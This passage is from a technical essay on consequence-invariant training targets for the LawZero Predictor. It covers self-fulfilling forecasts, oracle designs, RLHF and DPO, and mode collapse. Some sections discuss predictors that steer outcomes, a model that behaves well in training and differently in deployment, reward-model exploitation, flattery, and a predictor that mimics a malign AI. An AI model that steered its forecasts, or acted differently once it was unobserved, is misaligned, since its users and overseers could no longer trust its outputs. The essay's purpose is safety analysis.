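The walk also shows why the ban has to cover the choice between saved versions of a predictor. Suppose a developer measures log loss after deployment, which is the average negative log of the probability the predictor gave to each outcome. A predictor that always forecasts 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 per step. The predictor that steers the marker towards +3 has a loss of about 0.61, because steering makes the marker's moves easier to predict. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the developer would keep the one that steers because its loss is lower.

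### Limits of the definition

Invariance depends on the prior. Exchanging left and right is a relabeling only because the example's prior treats all released forecasts as equally probable. If the prior were certain that the system would steer towards +3, the mirrored forecasts would have zero probability, and the exchange would no longer preserve the prior. The posterior would correctly forecast a walk towards +3 and still count as invariant. Bengio and colleagues conclude that no definition the posterior satisfies can avoid dependence on the prior. They rely on a broad prior that favors short descriptions of the world and has many symmetries.

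The definition imposes no constraint where no suitable symmetry exists. If the past already determines an outcome, no relabeling can change it. Even when an outcome is open, a relabeling must preserve the logic of the whole world, so it can rarely just swap an event with its opposite. For example, swapping a bank's failure with its survival would also require changes to its customers, its accounts and the next day's news.

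We must also be able to ask the Predictor about the counterpart. The counterpart of "rain" was "the die shows 4 or more", but for real weather it might be a pattern of air movements that we could not describe in any practical question. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyze it.

For the same reason, invariance is hard to test. To demonstrate a violation, an inspector has to find a relabeling that changes the answer to some question, and failing to find one proves little. Certifying a training process from the model's outputs is harder still. Bengio and colleagues hope developers can instead build objectives that are invariant by design, and they expect that the requirement may eventually have to be relaxed.

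### Forecasts that change what they predict

Suppose depositors trust an AI system's published forecast of the chance of a run on their bank. If the forecast is below 0.3, they stay calm, and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.3 or higher, many of them rush to withdraw their money, and the chance is 0.9.

The Predictor has to distinguish between seeing a forecast and releasing one. If another forecaster announces 0.8, that is evidence about the bank, because the forecaster may have seen weak accounts. If the Predictor releases 0.8 itself, the release is not evidence about the accounts and can affect the bank only through the depositors' reaction. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat a released prediction as an *intervention*, a variable set from outside, and write it with the symbol "do" from the study of causation. An intervention can change the probabilities of future events but not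 of past ones.

For each possible forecast q, the posterior gives exactly one chance of a run:

P(run | do(forecast = q)) = 0.05 if q < 0.3, and 0.9 if q ≥ 0.3

A released forecast is accurate if it equals the chance that results from releasing it:

q = P(run | do(forecast = q))

A number that satisfies this equation is a *fixed point*. Here 0.05 and 0.9 are both fixed points, so either forecast would be accurate. The posterior gives the result of releasing each forecast but does not determine which to release.

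Publishing the posterior's answer to the plain question "Will there be a run?" does not avoid the choice. That answer averages over the forecasts the system might release. If all forecasts from 0 to 1 are equally probable, the answer is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.645. Publishing 0.645 would start a panic and raise the chance of a run to 0.9.

Economists studied this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces it to 1954 work by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon, who proved that an accurate public forecast exists under certain conditions, mainly that people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast. If reactions jump, there may be no accurate forecast.

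*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 70% or less therefore leads to a risk of 90%, and a higher forecast leads to a risk of 20%, so no forecast matches the resulting risk. A forecast of exactly 70% has the best expected score, and patients who receive it get no extra care.

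When there is no fixed point, Bengio and colleagues suggest releasing a forecast that comes close to satisfying the equation. In the hospital, the closest forecast is again 70%, which misses the true risk by 20 percentage points, while any higher forecast misses by more than 50 points. The harm check that LawZero describes might not catch the problem, because it compares the risk of releasing a forecast with the risk of releasing none, and a patient without a forecast may get no extra care either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the check assumes withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that other cases need separate analysis.

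### Choosing between accurate forecasts

In the bank example, choosing between 0.05 and 0.9 largely decides whether there is a run. Bengio and colleagues give this choice to the *Scaffold*, the software around the Predictor, and require it to follow explicit rules that people can audit. The rules may use performance on fixed data, how closely a forecast satisfies the fixed-point equation, or the predicted probability of harm.

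Performance on fixed data cannot separate the two forecasts, because they come from the same Predictor and the same data. Both also satisfy the equation exactly. Some other rule has to decide, and Fornasiere and colleagues suggest one that ignores consequences, which is to pick the answer that commits least about the future. If this means the less confident forecast, it would choose 0.9, because 0.9 is further from certainty than 0.05. The table compares it with other possible rules, first for this bank and then for one where an alarming forecast makes a run 99% probable:

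| Selection rule | Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 | Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected log loss | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Least confident | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Start at 0.1 and update until stable | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Start at 0.4 and update until stable | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Lowest predicted chance of a run | 0.05 | 0.05 |

So a rule that ignores consequences can still cause a run. The rule in the last row is designed to avoid one by comparing the outcomes. This comparison makes the whole system sensitive to consequences, which Bengio and colleagues accept as long as the preference stays outside the Predictor.

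Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose between accurate forecasts, and proposes removing the choice by having the system answer with a set of probabilities. Readers may take the whole set seriously or only part of it. The set is self-consistent if it contains exactly the probabilities that could result from these reactions. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists. To build it, the system starts with the probability of a run if it gives no answer, adds the probabilities that would result if readers adopted any part of the set so far, and repeats until nothing new appears.

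If the chance of a run without a forecast is 0.05, the answer is 0.05. But if depositors are already nervous and that chance is 0.4, announcing 0.4 would raise it to 0.9, so both numbers go into the set. The set is complete if depositors also run when they read the two numbers together. It leaves out 0.05, although that forecast would also come true.

Heitzig offers a more even-handed version that includes every accurate single forecast. Reported as a range, its answer for this bank would normally run from 0.05 to 0.9, which gives depositors very little information. Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions a real modeling decision, so the designers now choose instead of the system.

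Another approach is to ask for a forecast under each action a decision-maker might take. Hudson explains why this can fail if the forecaster's score depends on what happens next. Suppose a manager wants a project to succeed, and its true chance of success is 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the manager chooses plan A and the forecaster's expected log score is −0.69. If the forecaster falsely reports a 20% chance for plan A, the manager chooses plan B and the expected score rises to −0.56, because plan B's result is easier to predict.

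Hudson solves this by using at least two forecasters and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. Steering the manager towards a predictable plan then raises all their scores equally, so none gains an advantage. The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

### Oracles that ignore their own influence

An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. In an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes called an oracle *consequence-blind* if it ignores how its prediction could affect the world when choosing what to predict, and *consequence-aware* if it takes those effects into account. A consequence-blind oracle treats the rest of the world as fixed whatever it answers, so from its point of view only one prediction is correct.

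A blind oracle differs from a consequence-invariant Predictor because it leaves its own influence out of the forecast, whereas the Predictor can estimate that influence when someone asks about it. Blindness can therefore make forecasts wrong. If a bank run has a 0.4 chance of happening without a forecast, a blind oracle answers 0.4, even if depositors who read that answer raise the chance to 0.9.

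Rubi and Johannes considered blindness ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they did not know how to train for it. Historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's own forecast changed the outcome, so an oracle that would account for its influence can fit the data as well as one that would ignore it. The difference would appear only after deployment.

A related design, the *counterfactual oracle*, predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Developers could train one by hiding a small random share of its forecasts until the outcomes are known and updating the model only on those. Rubi and Johannes point out that users who want a hidden answer may ask again in different words, and the second answer would then affect the outcome used to train the model on the first.

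Using several counterfactual oracles can also bring the problem back. Suppose two companies publish forecasts for the bank, and each company's oracle predicts what would happen if depositors saw only the other company's forecast. If one publishes 0.4, the other predicts a panic and publishes 0.9. The first then updates to 0.9 as well, so both companies forecast a run that their forecasts have helped to cause.

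Heitzig objects to asking for a forecast that assumes nobody sees the answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows this assumption is false, so the forecast is not about their actual situation.

Rubi and Johannes also consider an oracle that predicts what would happen if people saw a forecast from a simpler, fixed system instead of its own. This gives a single answer without a search for a fixed point, but the choice of simpler system effectively determines that answer. In the bank example, the oracle's forecast is 0.05 if the simpler system's forecast is 0.1, and 0.9 if it is 0.4.

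### Objections to the training argument

Critics of predictor-only designs argue that a capable system may pursue consequences even if it is never trained on them. A system trained only on past data could still learn to reason about how to make its predictions succeed, and apply that reasoning once its answers affect the world. Defenders reply that a system that sacrifices accuracy to influence events would make errors during training, and the updates would remove the habit. The critics answer that a system able to recognize training could behave perfectly until deployment. The defenders find this implausible, because an early version would sometimes mistake training for deployment, and the updates would correct the resulting errors.

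Consequence-invariance does not settle this dispute, because it removes only direct rewards for steering. Steering could still arise by accident if it were correlated with something that training does reward. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this risk with their safety theorem, arguing that dangerous predictors are rare because they need many coordinated errors.

Hudson lists other ways an incentive to influence outcomes can arise without deliberate training on them. A model might search for the answer with the best expected score, or economic competition might favor some models over others. LawZero's ban applies to developers but not to customers, so if banks buy whichever forecaster has the best record, the market will favor forecasters whose predictions come true, including any that cause the outcomes they predict.

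Critics of the Scientist AI plan also argue that a system cannot learn what causes what from passive data without taking actions or making causal assumptions. Others respond that some useful assumptions are easy to supply, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The problem is especially hard for the effects of the Predictor's own answers because, as Heitzig notes, only a forecast that someone releases can be compared with an outcome. Fornasiere and colleagues also consider it an open problem to answer such "what if you said q?" questions accurately. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which forecasts affect results, and adding the records to the training data.

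Mistakes about this influence can be harmful even if the Predictor has no preferences. Suppose it wrongly estimates that depositors panic at any forecast of 0.03 or more, when the true threshold is 0.3. By that estimate, announcing 0.05 would start a run and any forecast below 0.03 would be too low to be accurate, so only 0.9 appears to satisfy the fixed-point equation. If the Scaffold releases that forecast, the run will probably happen and seem to confirm it.

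## Which posterior targets are independent of consequences?

The Predictor's target passes the invariance test because its likelihood concerns data that already exist. Other posteriors have likelihoods that score replies, molecules or patients' bookings, and Bengio and colleagues do not work out which of these posteriors would pass. The derivations below apply their definition to likelihoods of any kind and are not results from their paper. They show that a target can be a posterior and still fail the test, and that once the prior is fixed, whether it passes depends only on what the likelihood scores.

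### Any target can be written as a posterior

Choose any prior p and any target q over the same outputs. The only condition is that q gives no probability to outputs that have none under p. Now define a likelihood as the ratio of the two:

L(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Prior times likelihood is then p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x), so q is the posterior. If there are finitely many outputs, dividing every ratio q(x)/p(x) by the largest one gives numbers between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probabilities that an optimality variable is "yes".

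In the example of the bank whose depositors stay calm at a forecast of 0.05 and panic at 0.9, suppose each forecast has a prior probability of 50%, and a saboteur who wants a run publishes 0.9 on 99 days out of 100. Dividing the saboteur's probability of publishing each forecast by its prior probability gives 1.98 for 0.9 and 0.02 for 0.05, or 1 and about 0.01 after rescaling so that the larger ratio is 1. The saboteur's policy is therefore the exact posterior given an event that always follows a forecast of 0.9 and follows a forecast of 0.05 about 1% of the time.

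Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use the same ratio to fine-tune language models on human preferences without a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the reward-tilted posterior to get

r(x) = β log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) + β log Z,

where π is the fine-tuned model and π₀ the original. In the carpet example at β = 1, the logarithms of the three ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, recovers the rewards of 0, 1 and 2. We can apply the formula to any fine-tuned model, however developers produced it, so every such model is optimal for some reward.

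The claim that a system matches an unspecified posterior therefore excludes only outputs to which its prior gives zero probability. Ordinary language models give every text nonzero probability, so for them the claim excludes nothing.

We can also divide a target into prior and likelihood in more than one way. Levine notes that any preference among actions in the prior can move into the reward, and the same algebra can move a preference from the reward into the prior. If we multiply the saboteur's likelihood into the prior, the new prior favors 0.9 by 99 to 1, and a constant likelihood then gives the same posterior. A claim about a likelihood therefore means little unless someone has fixed the prior on other grounds.

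### A test for the likelihood

Let P₀(ω) be the prior probability of a world ω and L(ω) its likelihood, so that the posterior is P(ω) = P₀(ω) L(ω) / Z. Let σ be a relabeling, which exchanges worlds that share a past and preserves the prior. The counterpart of ω then has the posterior probability

P(σω) = P₀(σω) L(σω) / Z

= P₀(ω) L(σω) / Z, because σ preserves the prior.

This equals P(ω) exactly when L(σω) = L(ω). So a relabeling leaves the posterior unchanged if and only if each world has the same likelihood as its counterpart, except possibly on a set of worlds with total prior probability zero. Consequence-invariance requires this equality for every relabeling.

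If the probabilities of worlds match, so do the answers to conditional questions, because a conditional probability is a ratio of two sums of those probabilities. Matching answers guarantee matching probabilities only if we can ask about every event. A system that answers a limited range of questions could match a posterior with a lopsided likelihood without the lopsidedness showing in any of its answers.

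A likelihood of past data is always independent of consequences, because it depends on a world only through the data and whatever produced them, and a relabeling changes neither.

A likelihood that scores the future is generally not invariant under relabeling of possible futures. Bengio and colleagues represent chance so that possible futures are equally probable at the finest level of detail. If two complete futures share a past and have equal prior probability, exchanging them is a relabeling, so an invariant likelihood must give them the same score. If all complete futures that share a past have equal prior probability, an invariant likelihood can depend only on the past.

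Whether a likelihood passes the test depends on how finely the model describes the future. Suppose again that it rains if a ten-sided die shows 1 to 7, and let a likelihood give rainy worlds a score of 2 and dry ones a score of 1. The posterior probability of rain is 14/17, or 82%, but that of its counterpart event, "the die shows 4 or more", is only 11/17, or 65%. The likelihood fails because both events had a prior probability of 70%. In a cruder model that contained only "rain" at 70% and "dry" at 30%, no relabeling could exchange the two, so the same likelihood would pass. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence if the model describes the future coarsely.

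### Three ways to score two reminders

Suppose a clinic's system sends each patient either reminder A or reminder B, each with prior probability 1/2. Let G be the event that the patient books an appointment. Patients book 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. A ten-sided die can again represent chance. After A, the patient books unless the die shows 10, and after B, the patient books only if it shows 10. The two possible reminders and ten possible rolls give 20 equally probable futures.

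Bengio and colleagues count a system's released outputs among the future variables, so exchanging A and B while leaving the die unchanged is a relabeling. This relabeling turns "A goes out and the patient books" into "B goes out and the patient does not book". An invariant target must therefore give A and B the same probability, and must give a booking after A the same probability as no booking after B.

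The clinic could use any of three likelihoods:

- Past data: the likelihood is the probability of last year's records, which is the same whichever reminder goes out this year.
- Text score: a fixed reward model gives A 1 point and B 0 points. At β = 1, the likelihoods are e and 1.
- Outcome score: the likelihood is e² if the patient books and 1 otherwise, which corresponds to a reward of 2 for a booking.

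Under the outcome score, A has a weight of 0.9 × e² + 0.1 = 6.75 and B has a weight of 0.1 × e² + 0.9 = 1.64. Dividing by their sum gives A a probability of 0.80. The full results are:

| Likelihood | A | B | Booking, given A | No booking, given B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Text score | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Outcome score | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

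Only the past-data likelihood satisfies both requirements. The outcome score violates both because it favors A and overstates the chance of a booking, an optimism that comes from exact conditioning. Holding the dynamics fixed would remove the optimism, but the target would still favor A, with probability 0.83. The text score changes only the choice of reminder and leaves the booking forecasts correct.

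The two scores respond differently if we change the world so that patients book 90% of the time after B and 10% of the time after A. This change is not a relabeling, because the laws that connect reminders to bookings are part of the past in Bengio and colleagues' definition. Under the outcome score, the probability of B rises from 0.20 to 0.80. Under the text score, the probability of A stays at 0.73, and under the past-data likelihood, both reminders stay at 0.5.

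This second experiment resembles the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022), which proposes that agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The outcome-scoring target adapts in this way, but the text-scoring target does not, even though it fails the invariance test.

### When the scorer never sees the effects

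Fine-tuning with a fixed reward model is a case of text scoring, and one can reasonably argue either way about whether its target is independent of consequences.

One argument for independence is that once developers have frozen the reward model, a reply cannot raise its score through its effect on a reader. The score would be the same if nobody read the reply, and the target would not change if readers began to react differently.

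However, the scores came from annotators' choices, which are effects of the replies they read. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the language model wrote those replies before its preference training. Bengio and colleagues take this view when they write that RLHF explicitly rewards outputs for their "downstream effects on evaluator preferences". They mention flattery as a current example of misalignment, since a model that validates a user's dangerous beliefs can harm vulnerable people.

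In the clinic example, freezing the scorer may make little difference. Suppose developers fit a reward model to last year's bookings, and it gives A a score of 1.91 and B a score of 0.49, the logarithms of the two weights above. At β = 1, the target assigns A a probability of 80%, the same as under the live outcome score. Either way, the share of patients who book rises from 50% to 74%. The two targets differ only if patients' reactions to the reminders are reversed. The frozen target then still assigns 80% to A, and bookings fall to 26%. The live target shifts to assign 80% to B, which returns bookings to 74%.

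Freezing the scorer stops the target from responding to new effects, but the target still gives more weight to whatever used to produce the old ones. If the developers later refit the reward model to new bookings, the target will move to B. Whether the arrangement adapts in Kenton and colleagues' sense therefore depends on whether the "system" includes the developers who refit the scorer or only the frozen target.

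What the scores represent also matters, because a likelihood can fail the invariance test without depending on consequences. Suppose a language model is asked to calculate 17 × 23, and an automatic checker gives 1 point for 391 and 0 points for 389. If the two answers are equally probable beforehand, this likelihood fails the test, because exchanging them changes the score. But 391 scores higher because it is correct, regardless of what happens when someone reads it. Bengio and colleagues designed their definition for systems that answer questions about the world. If it is applied to a system that writes text, it rules out every preference between equally probable texts, including harmless preferences.

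The informal definition of consequence-independence fits these cases better, because it excludes a target only if the target favors an output because of the effects of releasing it. The checker meets this definition. A reward model fitted to last year's bookings does not, even when frozen, because it scores a reminder by the bookings the reminder is expected to produce. A reward model fitted to annotators' judgments meets it only to the extent that the annotators assessed the text itself, for example by looking for errors, rather than rewarding how the text made them feel.

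Korbak and colleagues point out that a language model can also exploit a reward model's errors. A text that scores well because of these errors may have neither good qualities nor pleasing effects, so we cannot always infer a target's preferences from the developers' intentions.

Direct preference optimization makes this middle case easy to overlook, because its training loss looks like ordinary learning from data. Developers adjust the language model on a fixed dataset of past comparisons until its implied rewards make the annotators' choices probable. The loss doesn't refer to the future, but its optimum is the same reward-tilted posterior as in RLHF. Developers fit the implied rewards using a likelihood that scores past judgments, but a second likelihood, which scores replies nobody has read yet, shapes the model's behavior. A fixed dataset is therefore not enough to show that a target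 is independent of consequences, because that also depends on what developers do with the fitted result.

### Where the main targets fall

The table shows how both experiments apply to the training targets described so far. The third column covers a change in the outputs' consequences, and the last column shows whether the likelihood itself favors some outputs over others.

| Target | What the likelihood scores | If the effects of outputs change | Favors some outputs? |
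|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's posterior | How well a possible world explains recorded data | Only forecasts of those effects change | No |
| GFlowNet over causal diagrams | How well a diagram explains recorded data | No change | No |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | Agreement with a known answer | No change | Yes, correct ones |
| GFlowNet over molecules | A predicted property of the molecule | No change until developers refit the scorer | Yes |
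| RLHF with a fixed reward model | Predicted human approval | No change until developers refit the scorer | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning on live outcomes | What happens after release | The target changes | Yes |

For reinforcement learning on live outcomes, the KL penalty weakens the preference for certain outcomes but does not change which outcomes are preferred. If the clinic counts real bookings and raises β from 1 to 10, the probability of A under exact conditioning falls from 0.80 to 0.54. That is close to the prior, but the remaining difference comes entirely from the bookings. Bengio and colleagues accordingly say that training the Predictor on its own interactions and their results would take it outside the setting they analyze.

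GFlowNets appear twice because they accept either kind of reward. The causal diagrams in the survey example are hypotheses about causes that were already operating when the survey took place, so a relabeling cannot exchange them. A diagram may become an output when someone publishes it, but the likelihood does not depend on what happens then.

Other GFlowNets search for objects with useful properties. *GFlowNet Foundations*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes two examples. Zhang and colleagues used a GFlowNet to choose the order in which a computer carries out a program's operations. A fast proxy estimates how long each order would take, and the GFlowNet proposes a varied set for slower tests on real hardware. Jain and colleagues used a GFlowNet as part of a loop that alternates between proposing and evaluating new antimicrobial peptides, which are short protein-like molecules that kill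 microbes.

Such a target stays fixed during each round and changes between rounds in response to results. For peptides, this updating is the purpose, and it seems harmless while the results are laboratory measurements. The same loop would be more worrying if the objects were messages and the results were readers' reactions.

### Modeling effects without scoring them

The Predictor's row in the table seems to contain an exception, because some of the Predictor's answers change when the effects of outputs change. For example, the correct probability of a booking after reminder A is 0.9 in the original world and 0.1 in the altered one. On a loose reading of Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, even an honest forecaster would count as one, since it would answer differently if the reminders worked differently.

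Leaving effects out of the model would be the wrong way to avoid this. The invariance test distinguishes predicting consequences from preferring them. It compares "Will the patient book after A?" with "Will the patient fail to book after B?", and the Predictor assigns 0.9 to both. So a target should count as "independent of consequences" if its likelihood doesn't score the consequences of outputs, even if the target contains information about them.

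The Scaffold's harm check needs that information. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. A Predictor with no model of what patches do would be useless for judging the risk. *AI Safety* also contrasts the Predictor with current frontier models, and says that developers reward those models' outputs for their downstream effects after deployment. That description fits training on live outcomes, but it fits training with a frozen reward model less well, because the effects behind the reward model's scores occurred before training.

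Heitzig similarly argues that an oracle's influence on the world is not a fault to correct, because people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer. He is worried about the choice between several accurate forecasts, which LawZero's design leaves to the Scaffold.

Heitzig would likewise train a network only to predict the result of each possible announcement and leave the selection to a separate search. Training then rewards the network only for accuracy, provided that no training signal passes back through the announcement the search selected. If one did, the network could learn to make some announcements look self-consistent and others not. The target would still be a posterior, but training would also reward the network for influencing which announcement the search selected.

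A system that pursues outcomes can also use an invariant posterior. Suppose the clinic's software queries the Predictor with "Given that the patient books, which reminder did we send?" By Bayes' rule, the answer is A with probability 0.9. The counterpart question is how likely B is given that the patient does not book. The Predictor's answer is also 0.9, so it passes the test. But if the software then chooses reminders using the probabilities from the first question, it sends A 90% of the time and 82% of patients book. Conditioning on a booking introduces the outcome score that the training target lacked. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not prevent people from building the Predictor into an agentic system. In this example, the preference for bookings is in the software that queries the Predictor, where people can inspect it.

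### Goals that come with the prior

So far the reminders have had equal prior probabilities. Now suppose the prior is a language model trained on reminders by people who wanted bookings, and that they wrote A 80% of the time. With a constant likelihood, the posterior also gives A a probability of 80%, which is the same preference that the outcome score produced from an even prior. The test does not detect this preference, because no relabeling can exchange two reminders with different prior probabilities. A target can therefore pass the test even when its prior reflects the goals of the people who wrote the training data.

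If the original model has picked up human drives by imitating human text, RLHF with a harmless reward would leave those drives in place, because the update multiplies the prior rather than replacing it. This weakens any argument that RLHF would be safe as long as the reward is harmless.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a related danger for language models that really are predictors. They compare such a model to a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the process that collects text from the internet. They write that a pure predictor would not seize computers to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. If part of the text comes from malign AI systems, an accurate continuation may contain what such a system would write. They add that we probably should not trust a person or a model doing their best to mimic a malign superintelligence.

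Bengio and colleagues respond to this problem partly by changing what the data mean. Their process, called *epistemic contextualization*, labels each item either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as a *communication act*, which records that somebody said something. For example, the data would state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than containing the bare claim. The Predictor then has to account for why the society said this, and the truth of the claim has a separate probability.

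Human goals become evidence in the same way. From the clinic's archive, the Predictor could learn that 80% of human writers would choose A, and that they do so because they want bookings. A text generator would itself write A at that rate, but the Predictor treats the figure as a belief about other people, and nothing in the design requires it to act as they would. Rafailov and colleagues give an example of why this difference is useful. Developers may want a language model to contain information about a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Rafailov and colleagues address this by fine-tuning on preferences. The LawZero design instead treats how many people would assert the claim and whether it is true as separate questions.

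Bengio and colleagues also do not start the Predictor from an existing language model, except in experiments that would compare the two kinds of training. Their broad prior over causal models is not obviously biased toward bookings, but its neutrality is an assumption. They posit but have not proved that mechanisms able to sustain a difficult harmful plan take up only a small part of the space of causal models.

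The evidence might really point to a hidden malicious agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain a model of such an agent without being one. If the Predictor came to explain much of its data by a malicious agent, people could discover this by asking for its explanations. Its forecasts of harm would also rise, because such an agent would be expected to do harm, and the Scaffold would then withhold more answers. This reply is convincing for the exact posterior. A trained network might still contain a harmful process masked by plausible explanations. Bengio and colleagues treat that as an error in approximating the target, which their safety theorem has to address.

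Contextualization also depends on correct labels. If the software that processes the archive labeled "A is the better reminder" as a fact rather than a writer's opinion, the writer's goal would enter the data as though it were a property of the world. Bengio and colleagues specify what this processing must achieve but do not yet provide an algorithm for it.

### When past data contain earlier outputs

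The invariance proof covers only a single training run, but text that one version of a system writes can end up in the next version's training data.

Suppose a language model writes two slogans, A and B, equally often, and readers are nine times as likely to quote A as B. Developers then train a second model to match the distribution of quotes, so it writes A 90% of the time. If readers keep quoting at the same rates and developers train a third model on quotes from the second, its data contain 81 quotes of A for each quote of B, and it writes A 98.8% of the time. Each model learned only from past data, and nobody rewarded it for being quoted.

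But each round multiplies a slogan's probability by the rate at which readers quote it, then rescales the probabilities. KL-regularized reinforcement learning would make the same update at β = 1, with the previous model as the prior and the logarithm of the quoting rate as the reward. So a series of runs can be mathematically identical to a series of updates that reward consequences, even if each run passes the test. The definition does not capture this because it treats each run's past as given, regardless of what produced it.

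The Predictor has some protection, because its data would record that readers quoted A, with the source and date of each quote. These records are evidence that A is popular. They should raise the Predictor's probability that A is true only as far as the quotes are evidence of truth, and that depends on where the readers got the slogan. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and an independent witness is twice as likely to assert it if it is true than if it is false. Nine independent witnesses would raise the odds to 512 to 1. If all nine were repeating an earlier Predictor's answer, the odds should not move, because that answer contains no information beyond the data behind it. A Predictor that could not distinguish these cases would assign its own answer a higher probability each time people repeated it.

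Correct records do not remove every feedback loop, because earlier outputs can also change the facts. If publishing a 0.9 probability of a bank run causes the run, the next Predictor should believe that it happened. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor gets no reward in its current training run for manipulating future data, because its own dataset is already fixed. That argument addresses planning ahead, but the slogans became more uniform without any planning. To rule out this kind of drift, developers would have to track which records exist because of earlier outputs and check whether successive posteriors are moving towards answers that reproduce themselves.

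## How closely do trained models match the posterior?

The equivalences in the earlier sections describe the optimum of an objective, which training may not reach. Developers often find that a language model gives nearly the same answer every time after fine-tuning, even when many answers would be acceptable. Researchers call this *mode collapse* (a mode is a region of high probability). In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe the usual symptom in models trained on automatically checked answers, which is that accuracy on a single attempt rises but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds often falls.

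A model's output distribution may be narrow because the target is narrow, because the model can't represent a broad target, or because optimization ended before reaching the target. In the first case, a collapsed model may match its posterior perfectly.

### When the target is already narrow

Dividing the target probabilities of two outputs cancels Z and leaves their odds:

p\*(x₁) / p\*(x₂) = π₀(x₁) / π₀(x₂) × exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

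Under the posterior, the odds between two outputs are their prior odds multiplied by exp(reward gap/β), where β is the weight on the KL penalty. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a common setting, the factor is more than 10⁴³. An output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice, which weakens the argument in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every output a nonzero probability.

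When two outputs have the same reward, their odds in the posterior equal their prior odds at every temperature β. If the original model wrote one correct proof nine times as often as another, lowering β will not change that ratio.

When one output has a higher reward but a lower prior probability than another, β determines which is more probable in the target. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one output has a reward of 0.75, and another has a reward of 1 but is about 6.7 times less probable under the original model. The two are equally probable in the target at β = 0.132. Lowering β from there makes the higher-reward output more probable than the other, and raising it does the reverse. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward output is more than a billion times as probable as the other.

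*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out a continuous case in which the prior consists of several bell-shaped clusters and the reward falls with the square of the distance from a chosen point. The target has the same form, but each cluster is narrower than in the prior and closer to the chosen point. As β approaches zero, all the clusters shrink onto that point.

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that models often lose diversity because training has solved the problem correctly. To remedy this, they change the target by adding a bonus to the reward of every good output, meaning one whose reward is above a threshold. The bonus is β times the logarithm of how many times rarer the output is than the most probable good one. For the two proofs at β = 0.01, the rarer one gets an extra 0.01 × log 9, or about 0.022 points, and the target then gives both the same probability. The bonus cancels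 the effect of the prior among good outputs, so the method gains variety by replacing the posterior rather than matching it better.

This was tested by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write either 1 or 2 at random, with one point for either number. The runs used several values of β and different random seeds. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one number, usually 1, which the original model favored. With the bonus, the model wrote both numbers about equally often in many runs.

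The formula does not fully explain the ordinary runs. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the target kept the original model's odds between them. Those odds favored 1, so the few runs that settled on 2 cannot have matched the target. The runs that settled on 1 matched it only if the original model almost never wrote 2.

The results on larger tasks were more modest. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests and scored its answers with a reward model not used in training. The bonus raised the score from 1.32 under GRPO, a standard algorithm described below, to 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one. The average number of functionally distinct answers rose from 3.96 to 4.14 and 4.62 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25, but a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning did not improve. In two drug-design tasks, the method found 4%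 more high-scoring molecules, but no more structurally distinct groups of them.

### When the model cannot represent the target

A network may be unable to represent its target at any setting of its weights. Dymetman (2026) analyzes this case for pass/fail rewards in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. As β approaches zero, the exact target approaches the filter described earlier, which removes wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, but training may push a model that cannot represent the target towards a quite different distribution.

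At temperature β, a model's score is its accuracy minus β times its KL divergence from the original model. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct, to which the filter gives probabilities of 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another gives a single correct answer 88% of the time and is wrong 2% of the time. Their divergences from the original model are 0.44 and 1.22, so they score 0.93 − 0.44β and 0.98 − 1.22β. When β is below about 0.064, the second model scores higher, although it is much further from the filter.

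A language model can easily concentrate its probability on one correct text, because it only has to learn which token comes next at each position. Spreading probability over all correct texts in the right proportions is harder, because the model has to get the probabilities right at every point where the texts branch. For some checkers, no model that writes token by token can do this.

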